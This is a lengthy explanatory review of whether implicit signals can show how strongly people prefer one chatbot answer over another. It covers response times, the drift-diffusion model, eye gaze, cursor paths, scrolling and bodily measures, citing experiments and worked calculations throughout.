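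The missing experiment would vary difficulty and quality separately. Each question would have a good and a bad answer, each written in both plain and dense prose. Readers would choose between the answers, and the researchers would check whether gaze still differs between good and bad answers when the prose is equally hard.

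## What choice experiments show about hesitation

Unlike the reading experiments, choice experiments measure preference, because each trial ends with a person picking one of two options. A computer records how long they take. People usually decide quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when they like both about equally. If this pattern held for a single comparison of two chatbot answers, response time would show how strong the preference is, which a click does not, and developers would get this information at no extra cost. The pattern holds well for averages over many quick choices between things like films or sums of money, but the evidence from real response times is much weaker for chatbot answers.

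### Time to read and time to choose

Response time includes the time spent taking in the options, which choice researchers call non-decision time, as well as the time spent deciding between them. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) notes that studies of pictures often treat non-decision time as constant, but that with language it may depend on the text.

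When people compare chatbot answers, non-decision time is probably most of the response time. Two 150-word answers take about 75 seconds to read. In the poll experiments described below, easy choices took about 2 seconds and hard ones about 4.5. Reading the answers in 10 percent less time shortens the total by about 7.5 seconds, three times the gap between an easy choice and a hard one. Subtracting an estimated reading time wouldn't fully isolate decision time, because people form opinions as they read. Someone who spots a glaring error in the first answer may only skim the second.

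These experiments don't apply directly to dwell time on a single answer either, because a person reading one answer is deciding when to stop rather than which of two answers is better.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes the decision itself, after the person has taken in options A and B:

1. Evidence starts at zero and builds up over time. Its average rate, the drift m, is the difference in value between A and B for this person.
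2. Random noise, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, pushes the total up and down along the way.
3. The person chooses A if the total reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. The threshold a represents caution, since a higher threshold requires more evidence.

Two formulas follow, where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows:

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

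mean decision time = (a / m) × tanh(am)

When m is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2am in place of the difference in scores, so the model adds a prediction about time to what reward models already assume about choices. With a = 1, it gives these values (the units of time are arbitrary):

| Difference in value (m) | Chooses the better option | Mean time | Mean choice | Mean choice / mean time |
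|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 |

The mean choice counts each choice of the better option as +1 and each choice of the worse one as −1, so it equals P − (1 − P) = tanh(am). Dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh and leaves m/a. This ratio shows why time adds information, since choices hardly change as a strong preference gets stronger. Between m = 2 and m = 4, the rate of picking the better option rises by less than two percentage points, which would take a lot of data to detect, while the mean time falls by half.

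Decision time also helps separate strength of preference from caution. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of caution (a) and preference strength (m), so a cautious person with a mild preference (a = 2, m = 1) picks the better option 98 percent of the time, as does a less cautious person with a strong preference (a = 1, m = 2). But the cautious person takes 1.93 units of time on average, four times as long as the other.

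These results describe averages, and single decision times vary widely around them. Suppose that m is either 0.2 or 2, with a = 1 in both cases. A choice that takes 1 unit, the typical time for the near-tie, multiplies the odds of a near-tie by only 2.0. A choice that takes 0.48 units, the typical time for the strong preference, multiplies the odds of a strong preference by 1.4. Both are weak evidence, about as weak as a single regression or a long pause. A choice that takes 2 units is much better evidence, multiplying the odds of a near-tie by 14, but in a real log very long times also include interruptions such as phone calls.

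### Evidence that slow choices are close ones

For *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, Wang and Zaman (2016) ran online polls in which people compared every pair from sets of five items, such as films, places or musicians. Supervised students took about 2 seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and l'Hôpital, and 89 percent chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and 41 percent chose *The Godfather*. Across all pairs, the more evenly the students split, the longer they took on average. The paper reports this strong correlation as 0.84 in one place and 0.74 in another.

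The slow response times when a group splits evenly suggest that many individuals found the choice hard. An even split could also occur if half the group loved *Titanic* and the other half loved *The Godfather*, but those people should choose fast.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, tested individuals more directly. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued money for others, or money later, and calculated how much the two options on each trial differed in value to them. Mean response time fell as the difference grew, both among 25 people dividing money with someone else and among 41 people choosing between money now and money later.

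Sawarni and colleagues cite Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) for the same conclusion, that slow decisions often mean the person found the options nearly equal. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) gave a theoretical condition under which noisy choices and response times together reveal which option a person really prefers. Their result ranks the options, but they did not develop a way to estimate a full model of someone's preferences.

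Echenique and his coauthors tested their method on response times from an earlier experiment in which people chose between money now and money later. They fitted a model to 100 choices from each participant and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6 percent. Using response times and choices together gave better predictions than using choices alone. The general method works with any model that can express the ratio of mean choice to mean time, including some alternatives to the drift-diffusion model. This matters because the basic drift-diffusion model predicts that, for any one pair of options, wrong choices take as long as right ones, but experimenters often find that errors are faster when the task is hard. An extended version accounts for this by letting the evidence start at a random point.

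### Reading causes off response times

Some psychologists have gone further and used the speed of a choice to infer what kind of thinking produced it. They draw on dual-process theory. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a commentary on the article by Krajbich's team, describes this theory as the claim that the mind has two types of processing, one triggered automatically and one deliberate. These psychologists argue that if people are quicker to share than to be selfish, sharing is the intuitive response.

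Krajbich and colleagues object that this is reverse inference, and that the difference in value between the options explains the response times without any second process. They imagine an experimenter who asks people to choose between ales and bourbons. If the ales are mostly better than the bourbons, many trials will involve a strong preference for ale, and ale choices will be faster. Another experimenter who offers better bourbons will find the opposite, and the two will disagree about which drink people intuitively favor.

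They then produced this effect in real data. In the money-sharing experiment, selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100, but neither kind was faster after controlling for the difference in value. The raw gap therefore isn't good evidence that selfishness is intuitive. People had chosen selfishly 64 percent of the time, and those who usually chose generously tended to be slower when they were selfish. In the experiment on money now or later, people chose immediate and delayed money about equally fast. The team then dropped the 76 of 216 trials per person in which the delayed offer was likely to be more attractive. In the remaining trials, people chose immediate money 105 milliseconds faster, a statistically significant difference that came entirely from which trials the team kept.

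The third experiment repeated a well-known study by Rand, Greene and Nowak. They had found that people who decided faster gave more to a common pot, and had concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich's team had 175 people play at three rates of return. The table shows how much of their money people contributed.

| Return to each of the four players per unit contributed | Faster half of players | Slower half of players |
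|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the original study) | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

The middle difference is not statistically significant, but the other two are, and they point in opposite directions. Fast players were selfish when sharing was expensive and generous when it was cheap. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* also says that researchers must control for task difficulty and differences between people before inferring anything from speed. It adds, citing Myrseth and Wollbrant, that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough to involve deliberation.

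The same mistake is easy to make with chatbot answers. If annotators, the people paid to compare answers, choose short answers faster than long ones, they may instinctively like brevity, or the short answers in the dataset may happen to be much better than the long ones paired with them.

### Length, speed, caution, fatigue and inattention

Even when the question is only how strong a preference is, several other things change response time:

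- Text length. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, examined MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons that records how long annotators took. Within a typical annotator's work, time correlated 0.47 with the length of the texts.
- Annotator speed. A slow reader with strong preferences can take longer over every pair than a fast reader with weak ones.
- Caution. Raising the threshold a slows people down and makes their choices more consistent, at the same strength of preference.
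- Fatigue. A tired annotator may slow down, or may stop caring and speed up, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. One precaution is to compare times only within a single work session.
- Inattention. Someone who clicks without reading is very fast.

Inattention is the most damaging of these for training, because quick, careless answers look like strong preferences. Wang and Zaman gave their polls to the 42 students and to 164 unsupervised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers took 2.11 seconds on average and the students 3.18. The less popular item in a pair got 30 percent of the workers' choices and 21 percent of the students', where clicking at random would give 50 percent. So the workers chose faster but more randomly, when a strong preference should have made them more consistent.

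With enough choices from one person, a developer can tell these patterns apart. Wang and Zaman's model includes an engagement score for each person, which affects both what they choose and how long they take, and it fitted the data better than standard choice models. But a developer can't compute this score from one comparison by an anonymous user.

### Response times in preference learning

Since 2025, several teams have proposed ways to add response times to the data that train reward models. The proposals differ in how much they assume about people, and most of their tests use simulated response times.

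Sawarni and colleagues start from the ratio of mean choice to mean time. Suppose that Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T the recorded time, t an estimate of the mean time for this pair, and r the difference in reward that the model is learning. An obvious approach is to minimize

(Y − r × t)²

With enough data this gives the right r, but only if t is right, and t is hard to estimate when each pair appears once. Their alternative first makes a rough estimate r₀ from choices alone, and then minimizes

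(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

The extra term makes errors in t largely cancel out. If t and r₀ are both 10 percent too high, the first method gives a reward difference about 9 percent too low, while the second is off by less than 1 percent. For simple linear rewards, the team also proves that the error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially with their method. The table above shows the same effect, with choices no longer changing while times continue to fall.

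All the response times in their experiments are simulated. Even for Pick-a-Pic, a real collection of AI-generated images, an existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model then generated both the choices and the times. The experiments show that the method works if people's choices and response times follow the drift-diffusion model, but they don't test whether this is the case.

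The method also assumes that everyone shares the same preferences. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop this assumption and try to estimate the average preference of a mixed group. To see why this is hard, suppose 80 percent of people mildly prefer answer A (m = 0.5) and 20 percent strongly prefer B (m = −3), with a = 1 for everyone. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favors B. But people choose A about 59 percent of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices will score A higher. Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean time gives 0.21, which also wrongly favors A.

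Their solution is to give every choice a weight that depends on its own response time, and then to average the weighted choices. They prove that this average is correct for any mix of preferences, provided that the threshold is known, and they show how to estimate the threshold from the times. With a = 1, the weights look like this:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
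| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |

So the method relies heavily on very fast choices, which inattentive people also make. If careless annotators clicked at random, their choices would cancel out and only add noise. But if they had a habit, such as always picking the longer answer, the method would treat it as an intense preference. Echenique and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

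Tests of the method used simulated data and real response times from 98 people, who together made 13,793 choices between money today and $10 later. The target was the average of these people's preferences, each estimated from that person's own choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the similarity between the estimate and the target, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without. These figures correspond to angles of about 4 and 6.5 degrees between the estimate and the target. That is a real improvement, though choices alone already gave a fairly good estimate. The tests involved no long texts.

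Kaufmann and colleagues assume much less about people. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar comparisons:

1. Put comparisons by the same annotator in one group.
2. Within the group, rank them from fastest to slowest, on the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences.
3. Train the reward model so that the gap in score between the chosen and the rejected answer follows this ranking, and so that the chosen answer scores higher in every pair.

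For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ (the faster) and s₂ (the slower), training raises

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which every real comparison has to beat. If the group has only one real comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The datasets were tiny, with 50 comparisons each, and the simulated annotators differed greatly in speed. The advantage was smallest when the times came from the drift-diffusion model, where accuracy on the full data rose from 76.3 to 77.7 percent. Ranking all annotators' times in a single list reduced accuracy to 69.9 percent, so using response times without accounting for who produced them can be worse than not using them at all.

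The team then trained reward models on MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four annotations each. The successful version ranked comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed and did not use response times. The team also tried using the real annotation times to rank pairs of comparisons that the same annotator had made on texts of similar length. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

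| What the ranking was based on | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (choices only) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Real annotation times | 47.2 |

Using the real times worked no better than using a random order, and clearly worse than leaving times out. On held-out comparisons from MultiPref itself, the real times and a random order again performed about the same (72.4 and 72.2 percent). The real times didn't help because they were only weakly related to agreement. Within a typical annotator's work, the correlation between time and agreement was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. It was −0.05 after the team also controlled for text length.

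As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, this isn't a fair test of hesitation. The recorded time covers rating several qualities and writing justifications as well as choosing. Agreement is also an imperfect standard, since four people can agree on a preference that each holds only slightly. A dataset that recorded the time to a single forced choice might do better. But the times companies already have will mostly be like MultiPref's.

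### Where people look while they choose

An eye tracker shows what happens during the delay. In 2010 Krajbich and colleagues proposed the attentional drift-diffusion model, in which, as Echenique and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper, the drift changes with the item the person is looking at. In its usual form, the person discounts the value of the other item by a factor θ between 0 and 1, and k sets the overall speed:

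drift while looking at A = k × (value of A − θ × value of B)

drift while looking at B = k × (θ × value of A − value of B)

Even in a model where looking causes choice, looking longer at an item can make a person less likely to choose it. Suppose that θ is 0.5. If both items have a value of 4, the drift is +2k while the person looks at A and −2k while they look at B, so they will tend to choose the item they look at more. If both items have a value of −4, the signs reverse, and they will tend to choose the item they look at less.

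People can also look at an option because they already like it. In the gaze cascade effect, people's eyes drift toward the option they are about to choose in roughly the last second before they respond. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that gaze influences preference as well as reflecting it. To separate the two, researchers have to control how long people look at each option and see whether their choices change, rather than just record where they look.

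Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded only gaze, but used a task very close to the one used to train image generators. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts, each with two AI-generated images side by side, and pressed a key for the image they preferred. They took 11 seconds per choice on average. Until about a second before the key press, they looked at the two images equally. When they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image about 80 percent of the time.

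A model given only the image a person looked at last predicted the choice with 76 percent accuracy, and adding the other gaze measures didn't improve it. Without the last location, accuracy fell to 68 percent. The team takes this as a sign that gaze favors the chosen image throughout the trial. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the whole difference in dwell time comes from the final second, when many people may have been looking at the image they had already picked. People spent 2.30 seconds on the chosen image and 2.13 on the other, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of time spent on the chosen image rises from 50 to 80 percent over the last second, it averages about 65 percent, which gives that image up to 0.3 seconds more than the other.

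The results on confidence are more promising. After each choice, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A model that always guessed "not high" would be right 55 percent of the time. Response time alone raised this to 58.1 percent, and the number of times the eyes switched between the two images raised it to 66.1 percent. The gap narrows on a measure of how often a model ranks a confident choice above an uncertain one, where response time scored 0.66 and switching 0.70. Switching doesn't just reflect longer trials, since people switched 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. (A cursor path that curves toward the rejected option may be a similar sign of indecision.)

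Predicting confidence is also more useful for training than predicting preference, because the key press already records which image the person preferred. A developer could use predicted confidence to give uncertain choices less weight. Switching between options is probably a less reliable sign of confidence for text. People can compare two pictures at a glance, but they usually have to read most of one answer before comparing it with the other, and someone who looks back at the first answer may be checking a fact they have forgotten.

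## What cursor and scroll studies show

Nearly all websites can log mouse movements, but few can record eye movements. Chang and colleagues have used mouse logs to help predict which chatbot answer a person prefers. Most of the evidence on what cursor movements mean, however, comes from web searches, surveys and psychology experiments. In these settings, researchers have used the cursor's position as a stand-in for gaze, its path as a sign of indecision, and its pauses and reversals as signs of difficulty or stress. The cursor is most informative in the second before a click and on short survey questions, and least informative when people sit still and read, which is most of what they do with a chatbot answer.

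### Where people point and where they look

Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, recorded the gaze and cursor positions of 38 people during web searches. The cursor was on average 178 pixels from where the person was looking on results pages, and 215 pixels away on the pages people opened from there. On the study's monitor, 178 pixels is 4.7 centimeters, or about 5.6 degrees of visual angle, so the cursor located gaze less accurately than WebGazer, which has an error of 4.17 degrees. The larger distance is more relevant to chatbot answers because they are running text. Both averages probably understate the distance between cursor and gaze, because the computer logged the cursor's position only when it moved.

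Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, went back to the recordings of 36 of these people and classified the cursor's behavior. They counted the cursor as idle if it stayed still for at least a second, as following text if it moved right along a line and back again, and as heading for a click in the second before one.

| Cursor activity | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
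|---|---|---|
| Idle | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
| Moving around the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
| Following text | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
| Heading for a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |
| Clicking | (instant) | 74 pixels |

Gaze and cursor were close together only around clicks, when the click already shows what the person was interested in. More than half the time, the cursor stood still while the eyes moved around the page. Even when people ran the cursor along the text, it was typically 150 pixels from where they were looking, the width of about 25 characters.

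The cursor also trailed the eyes by 700 milliseconds on average, with a range from 250 milliseconds to more than a second, and nobody's cursor led their gaze. A reader can make two or three fixations in 700 milliseconds. Correcting for the delay doesn't help much, since the typical error (a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was still 229 pixels at the best time shift.

Cursor behavior varied more between people than between search tasks. Some people kept the cursor within about 130 pixels of their gaze on average, while others kept it about 280 pixels away. One person left the cursor idle 29 percent of the time, and another 79 percent. A ten-second pause is therefore unusual for some users and normal for others.

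The 2012 team reduced the typical error from 237 to 186 pixels with a model that also used the time since the page loaded and the time since the cursor last moved. The predictions tended to stay near the middle of the screen, which limits large errors and may explain some of the gain. The time since the page loaded mattered more than the cursor's position for predicting the horizontal position of the gaze.

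A developer might not need to know the exact word, though. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Hauger's group, which used the cursor to predict which paragraph people were reading on instructional pages about the board game Go, with 79 percent accuracy. Cursor logs can also cover people who never click. The 2011 team collected them from 366,473 searches by Microsoft employees and used them to help separate people who left a results page because it had answered their question from people who gave up. A chatbot developer would want to make the same distinction, because chatbot users rarely have anything to click. But knowing roughly where someone pointed is weak evidence of how good the page was. In an earlier study of 75 students and more than 2,500 web pages, which both teams cite, the time the cursor spent moving could identify only highly irrelevant pages.

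### Choosing a film

*Through Their Eyes*, by Lingfeng Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports a stronger link between the cursor and preference. (The search studies are by Jeff Huang.) The paper reanalyzes 575 sessions in which people looked at a page of 15 films and clicked on one. For each session, it adds up how long the person's gaze and cursor rested on each film. In more than 90 percent of sessions, the clicked film was among the two with the longest gaze and cursor time. Two films picked at random would include the clicked one 13 percent of the time.

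Part of this link is mechanical. People have to move the cursor onto a film to click on it, and they look at a target before they click it, as Papoutsaki, Laskey and Huang point out in *SearchGazer*. The final approach therefore adds both cursor time and gaze time to the chosen film. If someone doesn't touch the mouse until they have decided, the chosen film may be the only one the cursor rests on.

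The team could drop the last second or two of each session and rank the films again to see how much of the link remains. The link might shrink a lot, because in the experiment with pairs of AI-generated images, people looked at both images equally until about a second before they chose. The analysis also left out every session that did not end in a click, so it can't show how people behave when they look through the page and find nothing they want.

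Huang and colleagues used the result as a reason to train a simulated user, built on a vision-language model, to attend to the films that a real user looks at. The mechanical part matters less there because the simulator is meant to predict clicks. It matters a lot for anyone inferring preference from how long a cursor rests on a chatbot's paragraph, where no click follows.

### Paths that bend toward the other option

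Psychologists use the cursor's path to study indecision, in experiments that force people to point at one of two options. A typical trial runs like this:

1. The person clicks a start button at the bottom center of the screen.
2. A word such as "whale" appears, and the person has to click "mammal" in one top corner or "fish" in the other.
3. The computer records the cursor's position dozens of times a second until the click.
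4. The researcher draws a straight line from the start to the chosen option and measures how far the real path strays from it toward the rejected one.

If the start is at (0, 0), "mammal" is at (−3, 4) and "fish" is at (3, 4), a path straight to "mammal" has a deviation of 0. A path that bulges out as far as (1, 2) has a deviation of 2, and one that goes all the way to "fish" before turning around has a deviation of 4.8. Researchers also use the average deviation, the area between the path and the straight line to "mammal", and the number of times the cursor changes direction.

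*Lost to translation* credits Spivey and colleagues with first combining mouse tracking with this kind of analysis. They reasoned that an option pulls the hand toward it while the person is still considering it. Freeman and Ambady, who wrote widely used software for these experiments, added that two competing options should make the path less smooth as well as more curved.

*Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a repeat of the whale experiment with 60 people and 19 animals. As expected, cursor paths bent further toward the wrong category for untypical animals like whales than for typical ones. The effect was between 0.26 and 0.60 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The measures are far from independent (those for curvature correlate at 0.79 to 0.99), so agreement between them adds little evidence.

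The average path was also misleading. Most people either went straight to the right answer or went to the wrong one first and then turned around. If three people in four go straight (a deviation of 0) and the fourth goes to "fish" first (4.8), the average deviation is 1.2, which looks like a slight hesitation that none of them had. Atypical animals mostly changed how many people went to the wrong answer first. For a single choice, then, a complete change of direction is probably more informative than a slight curve.

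The rules of the experiment alter the result too. Schoemann, O’Hora and colleagues (2020), in *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition*, reviewed 167 experiments and found three kinds of start rule:

- In about 60 percent of the experiments whose start rule they could identify, people could wait as long as they liked before moving.
- In 31 percent, they had to start moving within a time limit, which ranged from 250 milliseconds to 2 seconds.
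- In 8 percent, the word or picture appeared only once the cursor was already moving.

People who can wait before moving the cursor often decide first and then move in a straight line, so the path doesn't show how they decided. Four experiments compared letting people wait with having them start while already moving, and waiting made movements less consistent in all four. In the whale task, the size of the effect depended on the start rule and on whether people had to click the answer or only move the cursor onto it.

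There is less evidence on button layout. One of the four experiments moved the answer boxes, and the review reports that the effect appeared in every layout and changed in size only when people no longer had to click. But layout determines which movements count as wavering, because people hesitate sideways between two corners and up and down in a list. Few experiments would be easy to compare anyway, because only 17 percent reported how fast the cursor moved relative to the hand.

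Comparing two chatbot answers is an extreme case of a task that lets people wait before moving the cursor. The person reads for a minute or more, may have decided halfway through the second answer, and only then moves the cursor to a button from wherever it was. The cursor's path will therefore mostly reflect its starting distance from the button. A possible exception is when someone reaches the button for answer A and then turns back to B.

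### Hovering over hard questions

Online surveys have no interviewer to notice when a question puzzles someone, so Horwitz, Kreuter and Conrad (2017), in *Using mouse movements to predict web survey response difficulty*, tested whether cursor movements could reveal it. They classified people's movements by hand in a laboratory and compared them with how difficult people said the questions were. Three movements predicted difficulty: resting the cursor on the question for more than two seconds, resting it on an answer for that long, and going back and forth between parts of the page. Combining these movements with response time predicted difficulty considerably better than response time alone.

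Fernández-Fontelo, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting respondent difficulty in web surveys*, automated the method and tried it on a real survey about employment in Germany. Respondents were randomly given an easy or a hard version of three questions. The hard versions had long-winded answer options or listed them in a scrambled order. For all three questions, models predicted which version a person had seen better with a full set of mouse measures than with response time alone, and better still when the team compared each person with their own behavior on eight ordinary questions. However, the version a person saw is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some people presumably had no trouble with the hard one.

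Long-winded options also contain more text, so the cursor movements may have reflected length and not difficulty. Leipold, Kieslich and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Detecting Respondent Burden in Online Surveys*. They gave 292 people eight general-knowledge questions and independently varied the length of the text (by putting uninformative sentences before the question), the wording (such as "deities" for "gods") and how similar the answer options were. The table shows the size of each effect in standardized units, with pauses defined as stops of more than half a second.

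| Change to the question | Pauses | Vertical reversals | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.312 |
| Less common words | 0.131 | 0.038 | 0.166 |
| More similar options | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.137 |

The team had expected pauses to depend most on wording and reversals to depend most on the answer options. Question length had the largest effect on both, although people answered long questions about as accurately as short ones. Cursor data therefore has the same problem as reading time, and a long chatbot answer will produce more pauses than a short one even if it is perfectly clear.

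After length, the results did follow the team's predictions. Wording affected pauses more than the options did, and the options affected reversals more than wording did. A survey designer with hundreds of respondents could use that difference to find what is wrong with a question. A single response is much harder to interpret, because all three changes together account for only about 5 percent of the variation in pauses and 1 percent of the variation in reversals.

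### Stress and mood

Researchers have also tried to detect feelings from how people use a mouse. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, followed 70 office workers for seven weeks. Neither mouse speed nor accuracy predicted stress alone, but the combination did. Stress was more likely when people moved the mouse fast with many corrections, or slowly with few. When speed was one standard deviation higher and accuracy one standard deviation lower, the odds of stress were 1.53 times as high. Since people reported stress in 10 percent of the recordings, that raises the probability to about 15 percent.

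Larger studies have found less. Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse*, had 994 people do four mouse tasks online. About half also did a hard counting task, which the researchers presented as part of an intelligence test, and the others did an easy one. Of 59 comparisons between the groups, one was significant after correction for the number of tests. The best of 24 models identified the stressed group with 59 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The test isn't decisive, because the stressed group rated its stress only 0.14 standard deviations higher than the other group did. But the mouse data also didn't predict how individuals said they felt.

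Freihaut and Göritz (2024), in *Show Me How You Use Your Mouse and I Tell You How You Feel?*, avoided the problem of creating stress artificially by tracking 179 people during two weeks of ordinary computer use. Every hour, they asked participants how good and how excited they felt. A model given only each person's identity explained 58 percent of the variation in how good people felt. Adding measures of mouse use lowered that to 47 percent, probably because the model had fit noise. They also reanalyzed the office workers' data and could not reliably predict stress in recordings that had not been used to train the model.

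Difficulty is probably easier to detect than mood because it changes what people have to do on the page, such as going back to the question or comparing options again, while a bad mood does not. Developers shouldn't expect cursor data to show whether an answer upset someone.

### Scrolling, and what remains on a phone

A developer can use a scroll log to work out how long each passage was visible, how fast the person moved through the text, and whether they came back to a passage. Suppose a 600-word answer fills three screens of 200 words, and the log shows 50 seconds on the first screen, 5 on the second and 30 on the third. At 240 words a minute, the reader had time for all of the first screen, about 20 words of the second and 120 of the third, so they skipped most of the second screen. The log doesn't show whether they read the other two, because they could have been doing something else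 while the text was visible, such as answering a text message.

How fast someone scrolls and whether they scroll back up are as ambiguous as skipping and rereading in eye movements. A reader who scrolls back may only want to copy a line of code. A 150-word answer that fits on one screen produces no scrolling.

This rough information is enough for some purposes. Huang and colleagues describe work by Buscher's group, which used scrolling and the visible part of the page to infer what interested people and improve their searches by adding related words. This could work as well as using eye movements. But adding a few search terms requires only a rough idea of which passages mattered, and a wrong guess does little harm.

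Phones have no cursor, so the log contains mainly taps and scrolls, without hovering or curved paths. The thumb's position during a scroll doesn't show what the person is reading. The small screen partly makes up for this, because the reader's place in the text can be estimated about three times as precisely when the screen shows 70 words as when it shows 200. People also scroll more often, which gives the developer more data.

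The survey and stress studies left out phone users, so they can't show how well cursor measures work for them. Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues could use only the 73 percent of respondents who had a mouse, and Leipold and colleagues told people to take part only if they had one. A developer who trained a chatbot on cursor data would be applying patterns from people at desks to everyone else.

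## What recordings of the body and brain show

Some watches record heart rate, and some headsets measure pupil size. These signals mostly reflect how alert or worked up someone is, or how hard they are thinking, and rarely whether they like what they are reading. Brain recordings come closer to showing what someone judges. Researchers can often detect from them that a person has just noticed an error, and have trained simulated robots on that response. With AI-written text, though, brain recordings have so far revealed little that the reader couldn't report by pressing a button.

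### Pupils, sweat, heartbeat and face

Most bodily signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch mostly does the opposite.

| Signal | Mechanism | What reliably moves it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | One muscle in the iris narrows the pupil, another widens it | Light | Mental effort, arousal, focusing on something close |
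| Skin conductance | Sympathetic nerves activate sweat glands, and damp skin conducts better | Arousal, anything new or startling | Deep breaths, movement, room temperature |
| Heart rate | Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up, parasympathetic nerves slow it down | Exercise, strong arousal | Posture, breathing, talking, caffeine |
| Facial movement | Muscles pull on the skin | Talking, deliberate expressions | Emotion, concentration, politeness, glare |

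Light is the main obstacle to interpreting pupil size outside a laboratory. It can change the pupils' diameter by several millimeters, while mental effort usually changes it by less than half a millimeter. If a reader scrolls from a white page to a dark photograph, their pupils will therefore widen a lot, whatever they think of the content. Under steady light, pupil size follows effort. Kahneman and Beatty (1966), in *Pupil Diameter and Load on Memory*, found that people's pupils widened with each extra digit they had to remember.

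Pupils also widen with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal. *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* (Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues, 2008) reports that people's pupils were larger when they looked at pleasant or unpleasant pictures than at neutral ones, and that skin conductance followed the same pattern. An answer that delights a reader and one that infuriates them could therefore produce the same pupil and skin conductance readings. Heart rate is even harder to interpret, because the heart often slows briefly when something catches a person's attention.

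The face carries some information about whether a feeling is pleasant. But *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a large review, concluded that people express the same emotion in very different ways. Angry people scowl only about 30 percent of the time, and people also scowl when they concentrate, as readers often do.

### One signal, many states

*Inferring Psychological Significance from Physiological Signals* (Cacioppo and Tassinary, 1990) sorts bodily signals by whether they accompany one mental state or several, and by whether the relation holds in every setting.

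| | Holds only in some settings | Holds in all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Several states produce the signal | Outcome | Concomitant |
| Only one state produces it | Marker | Invariant |

Reverse inference, or inferring a mental state from a bodily signal, is safe only when the signal is an invariant, which indicates that state in every setting, or a marker, which indicates it in a particular setting. Experimenters can sometimes create a marker by holding everything else fixed. For example, a wider pupil is good evidence of effort when the light is constant and the person is doing a single memory task, but not in someone's living room, where neither is controlled.

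Combining several signals might solve the problem if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* by pooling 202 laboratory studies. Emotions changed the body on average, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a lot within the same emotion, and the method of inducing it (such as a film or an imagined scene) explained little of the variation. Classifiers can still separate emotions better than chance within a single experiment, but a developer would need the same pattern to hold for new people in new settings.

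### Giving a chatbot someone's heart rate

*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) recorded people's heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin conductance as they worked on four tasks, with and without the AI assistant Copilot. None of these measures, which a wristband can record, changed significantly with Copilot or between tasks, although quality scores on two tasks were higher with Copilot.

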